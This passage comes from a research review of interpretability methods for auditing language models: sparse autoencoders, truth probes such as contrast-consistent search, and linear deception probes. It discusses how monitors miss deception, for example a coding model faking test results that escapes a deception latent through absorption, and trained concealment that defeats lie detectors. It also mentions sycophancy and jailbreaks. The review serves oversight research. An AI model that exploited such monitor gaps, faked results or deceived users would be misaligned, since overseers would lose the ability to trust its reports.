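The more hopeful reading is that the residual consists of noise and of rare concepts that larger dictionaries will eventually include. The link between frequency and coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet supports this, as does the shrinking linear part in the Gemma models. Templeton and colleagues also found a group of latents about earthquakes in their two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest. Completeness would then depend mainly on compute, though concepts that appear once in a billion tokens could require a great deal of it.

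The other reading is that part of the residual has a structure that no sum of a few directions can express. For example, a model might keep 500 independent quantities active on every token. An SAE limited to 100 active latents couldn't represent them all accurately at any practical size, even if each quantity had its own direction. If this reading is right, we would expect both the constant term in OpenAI's scaling law and the steady nonlinear error in the Gemma models. But both are trends over a limited range of sizes, and the nonlinear error could still come partly from faults in the SAEs.

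What a dictionary leaves unexplained may depend on its training data as well as its size. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that even an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the residual if the feature varies widely while the dictionary's latents are inactive. When dictionaries of several sizes trained on web text were applied to computer code, they also left patterns in the residual that an optimal dictionary for code would have absorbed. Adding code to the training data might fix this even if adding latents does not.

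The most direct way to help decide between the two readings is to build much larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents and see whether the nonlinear part begins to fall. Engels and colleagues also suggest adding a small component that can be active on every token. If this removed much of the residual, the missing structure would be linear but not sparse, and a different tool could capture it.

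Researchers could also take a rare concept that the model is known to represent, train a linear probe for it on the residual alone, and test whether the probe detects the concept in new text. If it does, the dictionary has missed at least part of a linear feature. They could then move that part of the residual into the activations for another text to test whether the model uses it. A probe that finds nothing would be harder to interpret, because the concept might be spread across existing latents or stored in a nonlinear form.

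In the meantime, a monitor can measure the residual on every token and raise an alarm when it is unusually long. This might catch inputs like the scrambled malware request, where the dictionary fails badly, but it would be a poor way to detect a single missing concept. Suppose the residual is normally 45% as long as the centred activation, and the missing concept adds a component 10% as long as the activation, at right angles to the rest of the residual. The residual grows to √(0.45² + 0.10²), or about 46%, a change that ordinary variation between tokens could easily hide.

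## Whether a dictionary finds the model's own concepts

Several dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well and still divide them into different latents, so an auditor who treats one dictionary's latents as the model's own concepts needs a reason to prefer that dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that none breaks down into smaller ones. Many researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

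### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs found the model's own concepts, the seed would hardly matter. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests this with two SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each had 32,768 latents, and they were trained on the same text in the same order.

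Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average overlap, measured by the dot product. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by detector and pairing by dictionary direction gave it the same partner, with an overlap of at least 0.7 on both, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Even so, only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

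Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in a second dictionary responded to fragments of longer words, often in other languages. Each training run therefore misses some interpretable concepts that another run finds.

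Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the unmatched latents matter less than one would expect from their number. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent in one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model and dictionaries differed and the test left out the detectors.

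Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off random stable and unstable latents. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words. These results are reassuring about the model's ordinary behaviour, but they provide little evidence about a dangerous concept that hardly ever appears in ordinary text.

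The unstable latents from different runs also covered much the same region of activation space. The earlier colour example, with red, green and blue as arrows 120 degrees apart, shows how this can happen. Turning all three by 60 degrees gives yellow, cyan and magenta. Either set can produce every point in the plane by scaling and adding at most two arrows, but no arrow overlaps with one from the other set by more than 0.5. Comparing individual latents would therefore show no match between the two dictionaries, even though they describe the same plane.

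Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared plane is therefore enough to cause instability, but it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

### Splitting and combining

A dictionary's contents also depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It does little harm if the new latents are easy to recognise, but an auditor then has to know to watch all three.

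Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT-2 by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. A latent carried information the smaller dictionary lacked if it improved the reconstruction, and duplicated information already there if it made the reconstruction worse. A dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in a dictionary half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Others were finer versions of latents in the smaller dictionary, and some combined several of them.

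SAEs learn latents for combinations of concepts because of the way they are trained. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions. A small dictionary might have a latent for each. It reconstructs a blue square with "blue" and "square" both active at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. A larger dictionary can have a single "blue square" latent that points halfway between the two directions and reconstructs the same activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours nine latents for coloured shapes over six that match the model's own directions.

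Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 latents. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the labels of a latent's parts picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

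They conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and recommend trying several. The plan to check every feature in a model would therefore rely on a list that depends on the dictionary size the auditor chose.

### Absorption

The same preference for sparsity can make a latent stay inactive on cases that its label covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One latent appeared to mean "starts with S" and was active on most words that do. It was inactive on "short", though the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected the S.

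Another latent, for the word "short" itself, represented "starts with S" instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's "starts with S" direction by only 0.12, about a fifth as much as the general latent's did. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the general latent usually was on its words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off had little effect.

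Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. It occurs when one feature always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". The SAE can then represent both features with one latent, so the other latent doesn't have to activate, as with the blue square. In an artificial test with four perpendicular features and four latents, the SAE recovered every feature perfectly when the features occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. A dictionary can therefore fail to recover the features even if they are all linear and sparse.

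Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. The measure used probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where a single narrow latent takes over completely.

Absorption would be particularly harmful to a monitor that treats a latent's inactivity as evidence that a behavior is absent. Suppose a "deception" latent activates on lies about money, health and politics, but not on faked test results, because a narrower latent has absorbed those cases. The monitor would then miss a coding model that fakes its test results. Checking the passages on which the "deception" latent is most active wouldn't reveal the gap, since the missed cases aren't among them. An auditor would need a separate set of known examples of deception, varied enough to include faked test results.

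### Dictionaries for random networks

A good label doesn't prove that training put the concept into the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model labelled a sample of latents. To score each label, a language model read passages with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether those words were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave the network fresh random noise in place of each word.

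One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. But latents in the randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The share of latents that were stable across seeds also fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a randomised GPT-2.

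*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs recover known features. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 features, a few common and most rare. Four leading SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%.

On activations from Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose dictionary directions had to stay close to random starting points, with an overlap of at least 0.8. The restricted dictionaries came close on several standard tests:

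| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training can still shape the restricted directions, so they are less random than their starting points. An overlap of 0.8 with the starting point leaves a component of length 0.6 that training can set freely. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given concept by about 0.02, so training could tilt a latent towards a concept about thirty times as far as chance would.

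When the researchers froze the random directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. In at least one setting, completely frozen dictionaries still did as well as ordinary ones at detecting a concept with a single latent, probably because, among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. A developer who cites such scores in a safety case should at least report a random baseline's scores.

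### Tests on practical tasks

A more direct test of a dictionary is whether it helps with a task that matters. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe built from a few latents to work better on new kinds of data than an ordinary linear probe, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

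Their training data included harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's safety training. It also included harmless requests that quoted harmful text, for example to ask how many words it contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises. The score was the chance that the probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

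The linear probe for harmful intent scored over 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than one trained on the real activations, so the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct contained some of the information about harmful intent.

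The result doesn't show which assumption failed. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it. Or the model may have a single concept of harmful intent that the SAE learned badly. Either way, the dictionary failed to isolate a concept that a safety team wants, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

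Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising basketball players' names to judging whether one sentence implies another. To imitate someone who doesn't know in advance which method is best, they picked the best method on one set of examples and scored it on another. They did this once with only ordinary probes to choose from, and once with SAE probes as well. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average score.

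SAE probes also gave no improvement on average when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance because it was in another language, they often did worse than ordinary probes. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for scientific equipment. Dropping apparently irrelevant latents improved that probe, but only by 0.024.

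On this evidence, linear probes seem better for monitoring a known danger, and they also take less compute. A developer with labelled examples of harmful requests has little reason to train a dictionary first.

### Discovering what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. In each comparison, the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect or change it. A probe can use all the information in the activation, whereas an SAE's reconstruction can only lose some of it. But a probe can't list concepts that nobody has named. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for open questions, such as which concepts make people click on a headline or which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers.

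In the DeepMind study, for example, the team noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests very well. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in their datasets without an SAE, by reading the texts to which an ordinary probe gave the highest scores. SAEs may make such faults easier to find, but they aren't always necessary.

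For a search of this kind, seed dependence is a reason to train several dictionaries. Suppose each run has a one-in-four chance of giving some concept its own latent. One dictionary would probably miss the concept, but the chance that at least one of nine independent runs would include it is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. More runs won't help with a concept that SAEs never learn, so training several dictionaries is much less useful to an auditor who wants to show that a concept is absent.

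Other researchers are trying to make the dictionaries themselves more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. SAEs that penalise total activity are also much more stable than those that keep a fixed number of latents active, but they explain less variance at a similar sparsity (83% compared with 89%). A consistent dictionary may still be wrong, because the same error may appear in every run. Absorption is a likely example, because it lowers the training penalty whatever the seed.

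Some newer designs address absorption. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that general latents have to work without the narrower ones. Smith and colleagues considered this substantial progress. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges latents in a hierarchy and measures absorption with Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test.

### Dispositions with no representation of their own

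Better dictionaries would not resolve Smith's deeper objection that a model may have a disposition without representing it anywhere, like the chess program with no stored rule for knight moves. Goals can also be tacit. Many animals act much as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they do so through many separate behaviours and need not represent that aim. A model might similarly mislead its users through a collection of habits, without representing misleading them as a goal.

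Smith argues that some knowledge has to be tacit. A program that looked up a rule before every move would still need a mechanism to apply the rule. If that mechanism also looked up a rule, the problem would repeat, so eventually some mechanism must act without looking up a rule. Even when a representation exists, it may explain little. A latent for Arabic text shows that the model recognises Arabic, but not whether it does so from the alphabet or the grammar.

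One reply is that a model often represents the result of a tacit process even if it doesn't represent the reasons for it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, may choose a chess move because a long search favoured it. No part of the program has to represent why the move is good, but some part must represent the choice. The refusal directions in language models may work like this, and a monitor can read them without knowing how the model reached its decision. A monitor therefore has something to detect when the model makes a distinct decision to deceive, but not when deception is only the combined effect of many habits.

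Defenders can also argue that sustained deception is unlikely to be wholly tacit. To keep a false story consistent, a model has to track what is true and what it has told the user, and it would plausibly represent both. This argument is stronger for an elaborate plot than for a habit of flattering users or writing insecure code.

Smith accepts that much of this work can still be useful despite the objection. Researchers who want examples of worrying behaviour can look for whatever the model does represent, and an approximate account may be enough to debug a failure. The objection applies fully to a claim that something is absent from a model because it is missing from a catalogue of features. To support such a claim, an auditor would have to study how the model's parts together produce its behaviour, and even then there may be no single latent to monitor.

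## Finding what a model knows without labels

If a deceptive model does represent what is true, a tool that could read this representation would reveal when the model's statements contradict it. The obvious tool is a linear probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false, but such a probe may learn what people believe instead of what is true, as in the example of the diamond in the vault. If some labels are wrong because people hold false beliefs, a probe for what people believe fits the labels better than a probe for what is true.

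Astral Codex Ten describes the same problem in training the model itself. If the questioner marks every answer correctly, the model earns the same reward for telling the truth as for telling the questioner what they believe.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that predicts camera footage and ask how to train it to report what it knows about events off camera. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

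ARC, which published the report, sees the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Labels determine that mapping only where people can check it. If a doctored video fools the people providing the labels, more of their labels would only train a probe to repeat their mistake.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to do without labels. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, because exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in activation space with this structure:

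1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both versions and save the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and do the same for "no". Without this step, the probe could succeed just by detecting the final word.
4. Apply a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1. Call the results p+ for the "yes" version and p− for the "no" version. They are meant to be the probabilities that each version is true.
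5. Adjust the probe to minimise the average over all questions of (p+ − (1 − p−))² + min(p+, p−)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could minimise this term by giving 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. Giving 0 twice makes the second term 0 but the first term 1.

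After training, the answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p+ and 1 − p− is above 0.5. But the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", since a probe that scores false statements highly has about the same loss. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so no probe could score below 50%. They also suggest a way to choose without labels. A true statement joined to a false one by "and" makes a false statement, so the end where such combinations fall should be the false one.

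They tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions, including film reviews, news topics and common sense. The averages leave out one model that had trained on nine of the ten sets:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model, corrected for a bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other tasks, so the method had found something that was not specific to those reviews.

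In a test closer to the original aim, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt to try to make the model imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. CCS seems to have found knowledge that the model's answers hid, but the unusual format may have confused the model, since Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. They did not test CCS on models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

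### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that CCS's loss is compatible with any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be such a property, equal to 1 if a question has it and 0 if not. It could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. Now take a probe with p+ = h and p− = 1 − h. Its loss on every question is

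(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = (h − h)² + 0² = 0.

The second term is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. No probe can have a lower loss, and this one answers "yes" exactly when the question has an even number of letters. Ten questions allow 1,024 sets of yes-or-no answers, and each set has a probe with zero loss.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they are linear or that training would find them. Training could still find a probe that tracks truth if truth were the easiest property to find. Whether it is depends on the model, the prompts and the training method, and Farquhar and colleagues see no principled reason to expect it to be.

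### What the probes found instead

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs it instead detected perfectly which word ended the prompt. The runs differed only in the probe's random starting point.

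This result is puzzling at first, because both versions of a question end in the same word, yet CCS needs a direction that gives them opposite scores. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. A model may have a separate direction for a combination of two features, here the answer and the final word. The scores along such a direction might be:

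| Answer in the prompt | Ends in "Banana" | Ends in "Shed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 1 | −1 |
| "Negative" | −1 | 1 |

The two versions of each question get opposite scores, as CCS requires. A probe along this direction would classify every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative. Subtracting the average for each answer doesn't help, because each row already averages zero.

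Real data rarely contain such an arbitrary signal, so the next experiment used an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. CCS and two simpler label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the review correctly. With an instruction-tuned version of another model, T5, this happened only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

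These probes may have detected whether the two mentions of "positive" or "negative" in a prompt match, rather than what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that a direction representing this match would produce the same results. In either case, the probes gave the wrong answer whenever Alice was wrong.

In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and deliberately giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it never stated her answer to the question being tested. Almost half the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answers Alice would have given about companies, while CCS still did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers. An auditor who checked one of the affected probes only on other topics would have found nothing wrong.

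CCS's results also depended on the wording of the prompt even without a planted distraction. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the label-free methods did better when the prompt told the model to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. If a probe read the model's knowledge directly, these instructions shouldn't affect its results.

Logical consistency seems to explain little of CCS's success. A simpler method based on principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the direction along which the differences vary most. It ignores consistency, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy in Burns and colleagues' tests, almost as much as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies. They conclude that label-free methods find whatever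 feature is most prominent in the activations, which in Burns and colleagues' tests was often the correct answer.

### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained CCS probes on a 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, using simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In the model's last layer, the average probe output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting each group's average activation had failed to prevent this. These figures are for small non-linear probes, but other versions gave similar results.

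LLaMA may have been a hard case for CCS. Of the six models in the original study, only GPT-J shared LLaMA's basic design, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, and CCS was only 62% accurate on it. Most current chatbots also have this design.

Probes trained with labels also failed on negations. They scored 81–83% on scientific facts after training on other topics, but only 37–41% on negated facts. A probe unaffected by "not" would have scored about 18%, so the word had only a partial effect on these probes. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score only to 53–60%.

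Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training data would not remove the underlying problem. A probe trained with labels could learn "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community", and people can't rule out all such alternatives using only statements they can label. CCS can also use statements people can't label, but its consistency requirement can't rule out all the alternatives either. On any question where most people share an opinion, "most people believe this" holds for exactly one of a statement and its negation, just as truth does.

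They also object to treating the outputs of CCS as the model's degrees of belief. Suppose the model considers a statement 60% likely to be true. A probe that outputs 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty even when the model is uncertain. It does the same for statements with no clear truth value, such as "France is hexagonal". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) also argues that existing truth probes rest on flawed assumptions, and proposes a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

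### Repairing the method

Laurito and colleagues offer a remedy for some of the failures. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out whatever depends on the answer, and cluster the averages. They then subtract the average "yes" and "no" activations within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset. In the example above, the "Banana" prompts form one cluster. Every "positive" version in it scores 1 on the misleading direction, so subtracting their average leaves zero, and the probe can no longer use that direction.

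They tested this on Mistral 7B, using film reviews with the same kinds of distraction:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues also found Alice's opinion less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had. Her opinion reduced the accuracy of ordinary CCS on Mistral to near chance, but only a few of the probes tracked what Alice said.

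Clustering did not change the effect of the prompt's wording. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored about 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that attributed the answers to a careful professor, with or without clusters. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Detecting deception requires that distinction, because a deceptive model has to represent both what is true and what its audience is supposed to believe.

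Another option is to change the loss, as *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) does. This improves accuracy, but the probes' outputs cluster around 0.5, which Farquhar and colleagues take as a further reason to doubt that the outputs are probabilities.

### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the kind of test that Burns and colleagues had lacked. Across 12 tasks, they trained eight base models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, the error was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

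They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check only easy answers and wants to know when the model is wrong about hard ones. They scored a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The table shows how much of the gap between these two scores each method recovered.

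| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe with labels | 75% | Not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

The last column shows results for the way a developer would want to use a label-free method, since the point of dropping labels is to train on questions nobody can answer. CCS did worst there, scoring about 0.58. One likely reason is that Bob's answers are as consistent as the true ones, so including his questions gives the search another pattern that satisfies the loss.

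Prompt wording also affected these results. On Mistral 7B, ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct raised CCS's figure from 23% to 39% and PCA's from 35% to 67%. When the prompts varied in style and had no common ending, both figures fell slightly below zero.

CCS and PCA did have one advantage. Probes of these types that worked well on Alice's easy questions usually worked on Bob's hard ones too. Some probes trained with labels did well on Alice's questions but gave Bob's wrong answers on his, especially in later layers. Mallen and colleagues suggest designing a probe that uses labels but, like CCS, tends not to depend on who is answering.

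They also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the correct ones. An anomaly detector fitted to probe outputs on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. The name in the prompt may have helped the detector tell them apart, but its scores were lowest on tasks where the model had hardly learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it mainly responded to the errors.

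### Why a model might represent truth

Language models aren't trained to label statements as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they still develop a truth direction because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2% of the events mentioned had definitely not happened, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that recognises one false statement can therefore predict the next one better.

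One test of this idea used a very small transformer trained on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. The network memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 training steps, but its activations began to separate true statements from false ones along a line only after about 7,500. The network separates them by comparing the answer it has memorised with the one in the text. If the two match, parts of the activation cancel out and leave a shorter vector. A later step rescales all the vectors to the same length, which makes the network's next prediction more confident after a true statement than after a false one.

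Llama 3 8B's behavior fits this account. In one test, the right answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations made right answers more likely again. But a large model may use another mechanism, and Ravfogel and colleagues present theirs as only one possibility.

If this account is right, a truth direction would also be less useful to auditors than they want. In the toy network, "true" means whatever answer the training data usually gives. A direction that forms this way might mark a popular myth as true, and the account gives no reason to expect it to work on questions that the training data doesn't answer.

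### What failed

The search criterion clearly failed because too many properties satisfy logical consistency. In several experiments, CCS missed the right answer even though a probe trained with labels could find it in the same model. With random words in the prompt, the labelled probe scored 94% and CCS scored 53%. Mallen and colleagues also found that a probe trained on Bob's questions, with the correct answers as labels, recovered 98% of the gap, so the truth was still readable when the model gave Bob's wrong answers.

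This is evidence that truth directions exist for facts that people can check. The evidence that a single direction works everywhere is weaker. Labelled probes failed on negated facts, and Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a direction for factuality can reverse during a conversation.

It is also unclear whether these directions represent the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for a belief: the representation must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong. Probe accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. The steering result for Llama 3 8B is some evidence that the model uses the representation. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) adds to this evidence by finding that truth probes, applied to a model's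 own answers, predict when the model will retract them. The paper suggests that such probes may track what the model believes even where that differs from the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs at all. In a follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they accept that models may have no representation that meets their conditions, in which case there would be no belief for a probe to find.

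Adding more consistency rules probably wouldn't fix the label-free approach, because a capable model can simulate other people's beliefs, and a coherent person's beliefs obey the same rules as the truth. Burns has replied that a model may represent only a few such sets of beliefs, which researchers could list and choose between. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since representing the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

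Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people or the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. CCS may not meet even this standard when a user states an opinion in the prompt. Chatbots tend to agree with their users' misconceptions, and a CCS probe influenced by the same opinion would make the same mistake as the model it was meant to check.

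## Whether a concept keeps its meaning across contexts

A probe uses one set of labeled texts to find a useful direction, but a monitor has to apply that direction to other texts. Even without further training, the model may represent the concept differently in a new conversation. The new conversation may also show that the probe was responding to something other than the concept all along.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

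*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the best-known deception probes. The researchers instructed a model to be honest or dishonest, followed both instructions with simple factual statements, and fitted a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They judged each new response by averaging the probe's score over its tokens, and aimed for a threshold that flagged only 1% of ordinary, harmless responses.

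At that threshold, they reported catching at least 96% of lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of from each response's average. After they corrected the error, the probe caught 73% of lies. That is still useful, but when lies are rare, most of the responses it flags would be honest. Among 10,000 responses with ten lies, the probe would catch about seven lies and flag about 100 honest responses.

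Cooney and colleagues then tried the method on 31 open models, using prompts that gave the models various reasons to lie about trivia. Detection tended to improve with a model's general ability. But balanced accuracy fell from 85% to 52% on models that had learned in training to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so a probe that flagged nothing would score 50%.

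Training wasn't the only cause, since the probe also did little better than chance when a prompt told the original model to conceal that it knew the user's gender. A second probe read the activation at the model's yes or no answer to "did you lie?", a question added after each response. It scored 85% on the prompted secret but 65% on the trained models, so training probably did lower this probe's score.

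A good overall score can also hide a failure on one kind of lie. The usual summary, AUROC, is the chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models. These figures combine lies the models were instructed to tell with lies they told unprompted. At the threshold in use, the detectors flagged only 9% and 2% of the unprompted lies. The paper gives the subtlety of those lies as a partial excuse, but monitors are needed most for subtle lies.

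### Lies that look like honest answers

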